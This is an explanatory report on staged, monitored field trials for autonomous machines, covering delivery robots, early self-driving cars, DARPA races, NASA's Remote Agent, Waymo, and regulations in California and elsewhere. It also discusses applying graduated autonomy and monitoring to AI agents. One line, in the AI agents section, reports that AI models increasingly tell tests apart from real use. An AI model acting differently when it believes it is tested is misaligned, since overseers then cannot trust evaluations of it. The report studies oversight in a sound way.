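# Staged, monitored field trials as evidence for deploying autonomous AI agents

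## What a staged, monitored field trial is

A staged, monitored field trial gradually introduces a machine that acts on its own, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, into the real world. The developer starts with a small amount of operation under close supervision, keeps a record, and permits more operation or lighter supervision only when the record is good enough. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe this as common practice and a natural response to much uncertainty about a new system's safety. A little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, it justifies more confidence and then more operation.

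### The four parts

A staged, monitored field trial has four parts: limited exposure, a monitor that can intervene, a record of what happens, and a check to pass before the next stage.

Exposure is how much the system operates, measured in miles, hours or tasks. The operator limits it to reduce the damage an unknown defect can do before somebody notices. For example, ten robots in one suburb can hurt fewer people than a thousand across a country.

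The monitor watches the machine while it runs and can stop or correct it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, defines monitoring as watching and assessing, and supervising as also responding. A trial needs the response too, because observers who can only watch collect data but cannot prevent harm. The monitor may be a person aboard (such as a test car's safety driver), a person at a remote desk, or software. According to Bishop and colleagues, nearly all makers of autonomous vehicles fit software safety monitors, which check the vehicle's situation against preset limits and can take emergency action. Some are simple in principle, such as a function that brakes when a laser sensor detects that the vehicle is approaching a fixed obstacle too quickly. Ordinary traffic also produces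 dangers too complex for such simple detection.

The record has to cover the uneventful hours as well as the incidents, because two collisions in a hundred deliveries is a far higher rate than two in a million. It also has to define the harm being counted. Bishop and colleagues use the word "mishap" and let the analyst decide whether it means a death, any accident, or just a breach of a safety margin. Safety engineers would usually prefer to count every potential accident, but serious accidents are the ones that people report and log, so the available data may allow only a narrower count.

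The last part is the gate, the condition that the trial must meet before it moves on. For example, a gate might require no contact with a pedestrian in 2,000 hours and no more than one emergency stop by the attendant in every 50 hours. A developer who writes the condition down beforehand cannot later adjust it to fit the result. The developer also has to decide how demanding the condition should be. Bishop and colleagues ask whether 1,000 kilometres of safe driving should give 90% confidence in the next 100 kilometres or in the next 1,000. They call intuition notoriously unreliable on such questions and work out the answer mathematically. A gate can also return the machine to closer supervision if its record is bad.

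### One robot, five stages

Imagine a small wheeled robot that carries groceries along the pavements of one suburb.

The robot's software is first tested in simulation, where it steers a virtual robot through a computer model of the streets. Engineers can repeat dangerous situations as often as they need without hurting anyone, for example by having a simulated child step out from behind a parked van ten thousand times at slightly different speeds. But the model may differ from the real streets in ways that matter. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that engineers still lack rigorous methods for measuring how faithful a simulation is and for translating any shortfall into a level of risk.

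In shadow operation, the software runs on a robot on a real pavement but is not connected to the wheels. An employee steers the robot by hand while the software receives the same camera images and decides what it would do. Engineers later study where its decisions differed from the employee's. Carmakers use the same arrangement, and *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes how the human driver's decisions can also serve as training material. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a "ghost mode", in which the sensors and computers run while an electronic cut-off separates them from the steering and brakes. This stage adds the variety of real streets at almost no extra risk, but it cannot show the consequences of the software's own choices. For example, if the software would have swung left around a pushchair, engineers do not learn how the person pushing it would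 have reacted.

In supervised operation, the software controls the wheels while the employee walks behind with a stop button. The robot's choices now affect what happens next, including how passers-by behave around it. The research car in *EDGAR* runs on public roads with similar safeguards. Its software caps speed, acceleration and steering rate, and a safety driver can override the steering, brake and accelerator. The drawback is that the record covers the robot and its supervisor together, so a month without incidents may reflect good software or an alert employee.

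The employee then moves indoors and watches through the robot's cameras, perhaps with several robots on the screen. This stage shows how the robot copes when help is seconds away and how it behaves when the wireless link drops. SAE International draws a relevant distinction for road vehicles between remote driving, where a distant person steers and brakes in real time, and remote assistance, where the vehicle does all the driving and the person only advises it. For example, if a car stops in front of a large object, a remote assistant might see that it is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. A remote assistant cannot prevent a collision half a second away, so the robot must be able to stop safely without help.

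In unsupervised operation, nobody watches the robots live. Software on each robot checks for trouble, and staff answer alarms and read the logs afterwards. This is the first stage at which the company collects direct evidence about the service it wants to sell, because every earlier stage included human protection that the final product lacks. A cautious operator would therefore start with few robots, even if many ran in the previous stage. Stages can also overlap, with some robots running alone in a familiar district while others begin under escort in a new one.

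### Driving levels and the operating domain

People discussing self-driving cars often refer to six "levels" defined by SAE International. The levels describe how a system and a human divide the driving while the system is on.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
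| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important boundary for safety is between Levels 3 and 4. When a Level 3 system has a problem it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, and a person must take over. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, even if no one in the vehicle responds.

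It is tempting to read the levels as the stages of a trial, and this is a mistake. A level states what the manufacturer intends the finished system to do. SAE International is explicit that a Level 4 system on a test vehicle remains Level 4 although a test driver sits behind the wheel, and that the numbers imply no order of deployment. A company can thus take a Level 4 design through every stage of supervision without its ever having been a Level 2 or Level 3 product. (The levels cover motor vehicles on roads, so the grocery robot has no official level. Its design corresponds most closely to Level 4.)

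The operating domain, in the last column of the table, matters as much as the level number. The standard calls it the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions the makers designed the system for, such as places, weather, time of day, and types of road and traffic. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track. A Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower number.

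Evidence from a trial is likewise tied to its domain. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter safety, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a future fleet will work. The grocery robot's clean record on flat, dry pavements is weak evidence of how it will perform on icy hills.

### Finding faults and showing that mishaps are rare

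Engineers use a trial for two purposes that look the same to an observer. They use it to find and repair faults, and also, often with a regulator or an insurer in mind, to show that mishaps are rare enough to move to the next stage. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two to driving practice and a driving examination. During practice, the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that the learner gets wrong, whereas the examiner follows a set protocol and judges how the candidate drives now. Correcting forty mistakes during practice suggests that the lessons were useful, but it does not count as passing the examination.

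Removing many faults may barely improve reliability if each one rarely causes a failure. Zhao cites a study by E. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about one third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. (Zhao and colleagues give the share as over 60% in a 2025 paper, but the argument holds with either figure.) If failure rates add up, removing 100 such faults lowers the total by 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2 failures a year, which is ten times as much.

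The grocery robot's engineers could run into this problem. Suppose they stage encounters with loose dogs, fallen branches and marching bands, and fix a hundred faults, but the robot still misjudges one dropped kerb on its busiest route, and that kerb accounts for most of its mishaps.

Testers looking for faults rightly favour difficult and unusual situations. Estimating the mishap rate requires knowing how often each situation arises in real use, a distribution that software engineers call the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues apply this point to self-driving cars, whose makers rely heavily on selected high-risk scenarios because waiting for rare events on the road could take millions or billions of miles. A developer may complete every scenario on a list and still not know the chance of a crash in a randomly chosen mile of driving, because the list does not show how often each situation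 occurs.

Repairs also make it harder to predict future safety from past operation. The simplest method assumes that neither the machine nor its use changes in between. Each repair breaks that assumption, so fixing faults can improve a robot while weakening the statistical evidence about its safety. Bishop and colleagues allow that old evidence can still count if the developer demonstrates that the change did not make the system less safe. They caution that this may be hard to show for systems that rely on machine learning, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, because repairs might push the failure rate up and down without steadily improving it.

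The two jobs are partly compatible. Zhao notes that testers can oversample dangerous cases and then reweight the results to match real use, if they know the real frequencies well enough. Ordinary driving also uncovers faults, and tends to uncover those most likely to matter. Zhao and colleagues add that nobody has proved that selected scenarios are always better at finding faults. But a developer who wants one trial to do both jobs has to plan the sampling for both from the start.

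### Laboratory tests, trials and ordinary service

In a laboratory test, the tester chooses the situations and keeps outsiders away from the consequences, so the machine can run with fewer restraints. For example, the car in *EDGAR* has a mode without software limits on acceleration, for speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour, which its builders use only in closed test areas. In a field trial, the operator restrains the machine more because unplanned situations arise and bystanders share the risk.

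The line between a trial and ordinary commercial use is less sharp, because a company may charge fares during a trial, and a mature service still keeps logs and investigates accidents. A trial expands only when its safety record passes a gate, whereas an ordinary service usually expands with demand unless the operator finds a reason to stop. Some laws treat testing as a distinct activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, cites Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets a formal process for testing high-risk AI systems that includes registration, the consent of participants and plans for withdrawal.

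### AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a person describes the task in ordinary language and a language model decides, during the work, which actions to take, in what order and how many. A financial agent, for example, might query a database, fetch market prices, run a calculation and email the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the cycle of gathering information, acting and observing the outcome as the defining feature of an agent. Its glossary defines "action space" as everything an agent can reach through its tools and permissions, and measures autonomy by how seldom the agent pauses for approval.

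In principle, the four parts of a trial translate fairly easily to AI agents. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop would start in shadow operation, drafting decisions that nobody carries out while staff decide the same cases. Later a clerk would approve each refund, then only the large ones, and eventually only software would monitor the agent. Exposure would be the number of tasks, and the record would be a log of what the agent read and did. As for the gate, Casper and colleagues already advise organisations that use agents to set the conditions under which they will expand or restrict an agent's autonomy.

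One reason to want such trials is that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment. The report adds that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. This makes laboratory tests weaker evidence, a problem carmakers have not had to face.

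*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) argues that agents should gain autonomy gradually, as self-driving cars have. It is harder to say whether they can. The grocery robot works in a suburb with clear boundaries, and its collisions are hard to miss. An agent with a browser may reach systems and people that no one listed in advance, and it may do harm that nobody notices for weeks.

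## Trials of self-driving cars and robots before 2020

The staged trial grew out of about 25 years of demonstrations, races and test fleets. For much of that period, the people who ran them wanted to know whether a machine could do the job at all, which shaped what they recorded. Few set out to measure how often their machines would do harm.

### Two long drives in 1995

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a modified Pontiac minivan. A program called RALPH located the road ahead in video images and steered. The two researchers worked the throttle and brake throughout (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*). The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or about 98% (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015).

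In November 1995 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich sent VaMP, a converted Mercedes, from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back with computers controlling both steering and speed. The car drove itself for about 95% of the way, more than 1,600 kilometres, and reached 180 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of motorway. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, Dickmanns's own account, reports that this version of the car had no rearward vision, so the safety driver had to trigger each of more than 400 lane changes, which the car then carried out. At top speed the driver also had to look out for distant obstacles.

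Those percentages aren't a fair way to rank the two cars, because one of them only steered. They also don't show how often the human took over. The 50 miles that Navlab 5 didn't steer itself could have been one long detour or hundreds of brief interventions. Dickmanns's group recorded a more useful measure, the length of the stretches driven without interruption. Five exceeded 100 kilometres, and the longest was about 160, which is an hour or two of driving at the car's usual speeds.

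The group had made the trip to collect statistics on performance. Its main conclusion was that the next system should check the quality of its own results and detect its own errors at every level, from picking out edges in an image to choosing a manoeuvre. Until then, the safety driver had to notice when the car had lost the lane.

### A spacecraft that planned its own work

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run parts of Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the commands. One part of the program made plans, another (the "executive") carried them out, and a third inferred from sensor readings which components had failed.

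The team supervised from the ground by radio. Either the controllers or the probe's existing fault-protection software could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), Remote Agent reacted to slightly smaller deviations than the fault-protection software did, so it had the first chance to fix a fault. If it took too long, the fault-protection software would shut it down and deal with the fault itself.

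The team planned to widen Remote Agent's authority in two steps. In a 12-hour run, Remote Agent would only execute a plan made by engineers on the ground, with no ion thrusting. If that succeeded, it would make its own plans and operate the engine for six days. In March 1999 the mission's managers, who needed the probe on course for an asteroid in July, limited the thrusting, and the team compressed the six-day run into two days. Recovering from a spacecraft fault on 6 May then took about a week, and the managers reclaimed another week to prepare for the asteroid. With one week left, they skipped the 12-hour run and went straight to the two-day run. Bernard and colleagues take this as strong evidence of the confidence that ground testing had built, but it also shows schedule pressure removing a test that Remote Agent was meant to pass before it got more authority.

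The team ran several hundred different ground tests, many of them on six successive versions of the software, but nearly all used simplified simulators. Only about a dozen ran on the two most realistic testbeds, because these were scarce and could not run faster than real time.

The flight began on 17 May. About 20 hours in, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not stopped the engine's thrust on schedule. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. This deadlock could occur only if the wrong process reached a certain point first, and it had never happened in thousands of such races on the ground. Either the team was very unlucky or the timing on the spacecraft differed from that in the ground testbeds.

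The controllers stopped the experiment with an estimated 70% of its objectives met. The engineers quickly wrote a repair and designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The managers approved the run but kept the original software despite its known flaw, because it was well tested and the repaired version was not. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. The team's own change board had become similarly cautious before the flight, rejecting six of the last ten changes that engineers proposed.

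During the six-hour run, a sensor reading never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error proved harmless and the run finished. As Bernard and colleagues report, Remote Agent met 100% of its validation objectives, which were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a simulated fault. The week is much weaker evidence of reliability, because there were only two runs and both had an unforeseen software problem. The team recommended formal verification, a mathematical proof that code cannot enter a state such as the deadlock, for the core software that stays the same from mission to mission.

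### The DARPA races

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran three contests for vehicles with nobody aboard. Its staff supervised from outside and could stop the vehicles by radio in an emergency.

The first DARPA Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest robot to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. A DARPA control vehicle accompanied each robot. To qualify, a team had to pass a safety inspection and attempt a 1.4-mile obstacle course at a California racetrack, where officials also tested the emergency stops. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records that eight teams completed the course and 15 qualified, so at least seven qualified without finishing a course about one-hundredth the length of the race.

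No vehicle finished DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge. Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, covering 7.4 miles before it veered off a mountain switchback and got stuck on an embankment. Four failed in the start area or while leaving it, and two withdrew before the start. DARPA still called the event a success because it had wanted to bring new people and ideas into the field.

DARPA screened entrants in several stages, and much more strictly, for the second race on 8 October 2005. It received 195 applications, watched 136 videos and sent staff to 118 teams, whose vehicles each had to drive a standard course of about 200 metres three times. Forty-three teams went on to an eight-day qualifying event, and the best 23 reached the final. This time DARPA issued the emergency-stop units itself. A command centre tracked every robot, and either the centre or the crew following a robot could stop it if danger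 was developing.

Five vehicles completed the 132-mile route. Stanford's Stanley won at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. Officials halted TerraMax, a very large truck, at sunset with about 50 miles left because the crew following it could not safely continue in the dark, but they later let it finish. DARPA (2006) also checked its gates against the outcome, which was unusual in this history. Scores from the videos, site visits and qualifying event all correlated with performance in the final. The agency could make that comparison only for teams it had let through, but the correlations were at least some evidence that its gates selected for the right thing.

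The third contest, on 3 November 2007, added traffic. Eleven robots, out of 89 applicants, drove around a disused air base in California among 30 cars with professional drivers. Each robot had a chase vehicle with an emergency stop, and the command centre could halt every robot on the course at once. Officials also noted unsafe behaviour, which counted against a team's score. By mid-morning they had removed almost half the robots, including TerraMax, which they stopped just as it was about to drive into a building. Six robots finished. Stanford's car crossed the line first, a minute ahead of Carnegie Mellon's, but the robots had set off one by one, and according to DARPA the judges assessed each on its own running time and traffic infractions. MIT News lists Carnegie Mellon's car as the winner and Stanford's as second.

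The best record of what the supervisors did that day comes from two of the teams. In *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues combined the race webcast with data from the vehicles and listed two collisions and five close calls between robots in about six hours. DARPA's account describes the second of those collisions as the first true accident of the day, so the two sources count crashes differently. In several of the close calls, officials used the "pause" command, which stopped a robot until they released it. One pause helped cause a close call. Officials had paused a slow robot so that a faster one could pass, but the faster robot's software did not handle that situation, and the robot began to merge into the stationary car. A second pause stopped it before they collided.

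DARPA's pause came too late to prevent the collision between the MIT and Cornell cars. MIT's car treated anything moving slower than 3 metres a second as stationary. Cornell's car was creeping forward at about half that speed, so MIT's software planned a path close around it. About 0.55 seconds before contact, MIT's car no longer had a safe path and began an emergency stop. The pause followed 0.15 seconds later. MIT's car was still moving at 1.5 metres a second when the cars touched, and it stopped three-quarters of a second after that. Both cars were only scraped and resumed the race.

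### Google's cars, from two people aboard to none

Google began developing self-driving cars in secret in 2009 and tested them on public roads among people who had not agreed to take part. A driver sat ready to take over while a technician watched the navigation system, according to CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google*. The company's early evidence was mileage, and by 2010 the cars had driven 140,000 miles with what IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* calls "only occasional human intervention", and 1,000 miles with none. The only crash reported by then was a minor one caused by the driver of another car.

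In May 2012, Nevada officials tested a Google self-driving car on public roads and passed it. IEEE Spectrum's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* used the driving log to show that Google had chosen the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. Google's engineers also took control twice during the drive, so the officials were assessing the car and its crew together.

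That August, Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* reported more than 300,000 miles without an accident "under computer control" and announced that staff would soon use the cars alone instead of in pairs. The post gave no threshold that the record had to meet. Its wording also left out crashes that the drivers had prevented by taking over. Stanford CIS's *Google's Self-Driving Cars* quotes a quick calculation by Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford Law School. He found that the cars would need to drive themselves more than 725,000 representative miles without incident to give 99% confidence that they crashed less often than conventional cars. For fatal crashes, the figure was 300 million miles.

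The next step was a much bigger change, tried on a very small scale. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. By then the company was publishing monthly summaries of its mileage and collisions, but those miles came from cars with safety drivers. One uneventful ride showed that the trip was possible but added almost nothing to an estimate of risk.

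The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2017 Waymo published a report on its safety design and testing methods. The next month it announced that it was running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona, at first with an employee in the back. Much of the evidence Waymo cited came from simulation. In October 2018 it reported nearly 7 billion simulated miles, with 10 million more added each day (Waymo, 2018). Supervised road trials also carried risks. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, near Phoenix.

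Waymo opened its driverless service around Phoenix to the general public in October 2020. Remote staff could advise a car but did not drive it. About three weeks later, the company published data on 6.1 million miles driven in the area. Only 65,000 of those miles, about 1%, had nobody behind the wheel. When a safety driver took over during the other miles, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. It counted 29 predicted contacts alongside 18 real ones. This was a considerable improvement on reporting miles without an accident, although the 29 predicted contacts depended on the simulation's accuracy. Waymo did not reach a million miles with nobody behind the wheel until January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles*.

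### What the trials shared and left unmeasured

In nearly all of these trials, a person could end the run, and the organisers chose where and when the machine would operate. The organisers mostly recorded what the machine achieved, such as distance covered, races finished and objectives met. Until Waymo's 2020 data, hardly anyone published an estimate of the harm that supervisors had averted. The organisers also did not report how reliably the supervisors performed. The MIT and Cornell teams chose to investigate their low-speed collision, which is why the timing of the pause is known.

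The trials also mostly did not record the effect on other people unless there was a crash. After the 2007 race, DARPA said that its professional traffic drivers were unnerved because they could not make eye contact with the robots, and had started watching the robots' front wheels to guess where they would go.

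## How regulators stage permission for vehicles and robots today

DARPA and Google largely decided for themselves when a machine was ready for its next stage, but in California the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules with a fixed order: testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody in the driver's seat, then commercial deployment. Under the previous rules, a company could apply to deploy without having held a testing permit, according to Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load*.

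### California's three permits

Before its vehicles go on a public road, a company has to test them under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating domain. The company itself judges whether they performed well enough. It then applies for a permit to test with a safety driver. For this permit, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing requires $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, a driver training programme, and drivers with no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the previous ten years. Members of the public may ride in the test vehicles, but the company can't charge them.

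The company may apply to test without a driver after 50,000 miles in autonomous mode. The minimum is 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles (those rated above 10,000 pounds) and 10,000 for vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles an hour. The company must drive these miles "throughout" the operating domain. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 50 days. California DMV (2026) reported that companies with testing permits together drove more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025, or about 50,000 miles every two days.

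Before commercial deployment, a company whose vehicles need no driver must complete the minimum test mileage again with nobody in the driver's seat. The law firm Covington puts the total at 100,000 miles for light vehicles and one million for heavy ones. A Level 3 car, which needs a person ready to take over, can go straight from supervised testing to deployment. Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which did not change.

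Only makers of heavy vehicles may count test miles driven outside California. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each testing phase can come from other states, so at least 200,000 miles must be driven in California before a driverless truck is deployed. The company has to supply the same reports for out-of-state miles as for Californian ones, and the operating domain has to be the same or comparable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains "comparable" as similar in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings, and leaves officials to assess each case. Even with a permit, driverless trucks may not do some kinds of work, including moving hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversize loads and household goods (Cannon, 2026, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). They must also avoid local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, unless the roads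 lie on a direct route between depots or similar sites.

Applicants report the past year's collisions, hard braking, system failures and stranded vehicles, but the California DMV has not set a number of collisions that would rule out approval at any of these mileages. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for the deployment stage makes approval depend on whether the testing satisfies officials that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington notes that the rules do not define the phrase. A company therefore cannot know in advance whether two minor collisions in 50,000 miles would be acceptable, and two careful officials might disagree.

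### The safety case

Officials rely mostly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. California requires one for every permit, including the first. The safety case must address hardware and software faults, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, AI-specific risks, cybersecurity, and the safety of daily operations.

The DMV also lists 14 elements that the description of the case must cover or justify leaving out. Some are concrete. For remote operations, a company has to give the average and maximum delay on the link between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and describe how it tested that the service still works with those delays. The elements on remote operations, the operating domain, emergency services and misuse by passengers apply only to driverless testing and deployment.

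The DMV did not prescribe an engineering standard because, it said, no single standard covers automated driving. It also asks companies to describe how the evidence supports their argument, because the full evidence might be too technical and bulky to submit. Officials therefore start from the company's account of its tests, though they can ask for more and may bring in outside experts. No outside body has to audit the data, but the company signs its deployment documents under penalty of perjury.

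Even so, California asks for much more than the federal government does. For nearly a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. According to Covington, these are voluntary and tend to be high-level descriptions, and the agency neither approves nor comments on them.

### Changes, reports and restrictions

A company needs a modified permit if it changes the automation level, the type of road, the area, the days or hours of operation, or the vehicle model. It also needs one if it raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour or lifts a restriction, such as one on driving in fog. Each change requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 miles of testing for most light vehicles, or 250,000 for heavy ones. If the permit is for driverless testing, a safety driver must be aboard for those miles.

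New driving software is not among the seven. Companies give the software version when they apply, which California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says will help officials track risks by version. But a company needs 25,000 miles of new evidence to extend its service by an hour each evening and none to replace the software driving the car. This seems backwards, since Bishop and colleagues warn that a change to a machine-learning system can undermine its past record. Requiring 25,000 miles for every small update would probably be unworkable, but that objection does not apply to a major new version. The DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden.

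During testing, companies report monthly on miles driven, hard braking, system failures that made a safety driver take over, and driverless vehicles that stopped in a traffic lane and needed a human to move them. They must report every such system failure, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. Once they deploy, they report most of this data quarterly. Collision reports follow the federal timetable. The DMV no longer collects disengagement reports, which included routine and precautionary takeovers. It now considers those reports uninformative about safety.

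These reports come from the companies. Since July 2026, the DMV has had another source. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours.

If something goes wrong, officials can move a company back a stage without closing it down. They can reduce its fleet, operating area or hours, bar it from driving in certain weather, or require it to put a test driver back in the vehicle. The company gets the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it dealt with the problem. Officials can also suspend or revoke a permit, as they did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Before doing so, they normally give 15 days' notice for a testing permit and 30 for a deployment permit, but they can act at once if they find an imminent hazard.

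The rules may not last in this form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action, and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or otherwise negate the rules.

### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Britain has no mileage minimum, and companies can test on public roads without a special permit if they use a safety driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created an authorisation for self-driving vehicles that depends on whether the vehicle can travel "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard gives officials a clearer comparison than "unreasonable risk", but leaves open what evidence would show that a vehicle meets it.

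In June 2025 the British government brought forward its first commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026, and planned to implement the full Automated Vehicles Act in the second half of 2027. The pilots use a separate permit for passenger services. Officials must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities before granting one, and a service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The Act also lets government inspectors investigate incidents, so the company's account of a crash need not be the only one.

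The European Union relies more on testing by outsiders. Under a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer submits its design and safety documents to a national approval authority. A technical service, a testing body designated by the authority, then audits the company's safety management, checks whether its simulations are credible, and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. The regulation initially covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type each year. Member states still decide where an approved vehicle may operate.

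The same regulation gives an indicative target of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation. A car averaging 30 miles an hour would cover 300 million miles in that time. Manufacturers could not demonstrate this rate by test driving before approval, so they have to argue from other evidence that the vehicle will achieve it.

In Japan, national officials approve the vehicle and local officials approve the service. Since April 2023, the operator of a Level 4 service has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The operator submits a plan covering the route, the conditions and the people who will supervise, and the commission asks the local mayor for an opinion. The first permit went to a service in the town of Eiheiji, where small electric carts ran along a path about two kilometres long at up to 12 kilometres an hour. A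 plan for such a narrow domain is much easier to assess than a robotaxi company's application to serve a whole city.

### Texas

Texas has required far less. From 2017 a company could run driverless vehicles there without a state permit if it met general conditions, such as insurance and the ability to obey traffic law. Trucking Dive notes that Texas and other states allowed commercial driverless trucks while California was still developing its rules. Carrier Atlas reports that many Californian companies had to test their heaviest trucks in such states because they had no clear legal way to test them at home.

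In 2025, Texas Senate Bill 2807 introduced a state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. To obtain it, a company declares that its vehicles can obey traffic law, reach a minimal risk condition and record data, and supplies a plan for emergency services. Officials can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The law sets no minimum mileage and requires no safety case, so the company decides what evidence justifies removing the driver, and the state mostly acts afterwards.

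### Drones and pavement robots

Drone regulators have to consider what a drone flies over as well as how it behaves. In the European Union, an operator that wants to fly beyond the pilot's sight usually submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority. The standard method assigns the operation one of six assurance levels, based on the drone's size and speed, the number of people below and the chance of meeting other aircraft. At the lowest level, the operator can declare that it meets many of the safety requirements, while at the highest an independent party has to verify most of them. An operator can therefore start over empty land with modest evidence and provide stronger evidence when it wants to fly over a town.

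To certify the design of delivery drones, the US Federal Aviation Administration has required makers to accumulate flight hours in representative conditions without any failure that causes a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. In 2022, Matternet's M2 became the first delivery drone to receive such a certificate. The certificate covers the aircraft, but an operator still needs permission to fly it beyond the pilot's sight.

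Pavement delivery robots face some of the lightest rules. The Japanese law that created the Level 4 permit also lets companies run small, remotely supervised robots on pavements after notifying the public safety commission. It limits the robots' size and caps their speed at 6 kilometres an hour. These limits provide much of the safety assurance that evidence provides for cars, because a small robot moving at walking pace can cause only limited damage. Companies do not need official approval to switch from an attendant walking beside the robot to one monitoring it remotely.

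### The case for and against mileage minimums

A mileage minimum is easy to check, and a company cannot avoid it by submitting a polished safety case. A safety case can be persuasive but wrong, especially about situations its writers did not think of. Officials can also use the mileage to calculate rates from the reported collisions and failures. Because the miles must be driven in the intended domain, the company's remote staff and maintenance crews get some practice before the fleet grows, and the company gets some experience dealing with the local fire service.

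But 50,000 miles is very little statistical evidence, less than a tenth of the mileage Bryant Walker Smith calculated for Google's cars. The minimum is the same for one quiet suburb as for a large city, and California does not specify how many of the miles should be driven at night, in rain or in heavy traffic. A company in a hurry has a reason to favour easy driving as far as the requirement to test "throughout" the domain allows.

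Mileage requirements also burden some developers more than others. Ten trucks that each drive 1,000 miles a week need almost a year to complete one 500,000-mile phase, a delay that matters less to a large company than to a new one. A developer with excellent simulation and a long driving record elsewhere may learn little from the last few thousand miles. Light-vehicle makers have a stronger case for this objection, because California gives them no credit for driving in other states.

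On balance, California's 50,000-mile minimum is reasonable proof of basic experience, but not of safety. It would be stronger evidence if regulators tied it to a particular version of the software, as American officials tie a drone's test hours to a particular design. Under California's current rules, a company could drive most of the miles with one version and then remove the driver from cars running another.

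## What a period of safe operation can prove

Suppose a company drives California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without a crash. An excellent car would probably do this, but a mediocre one could too with a little luck. A bad car would need more luck to produce a longer record, and how much more is easy to calculate.

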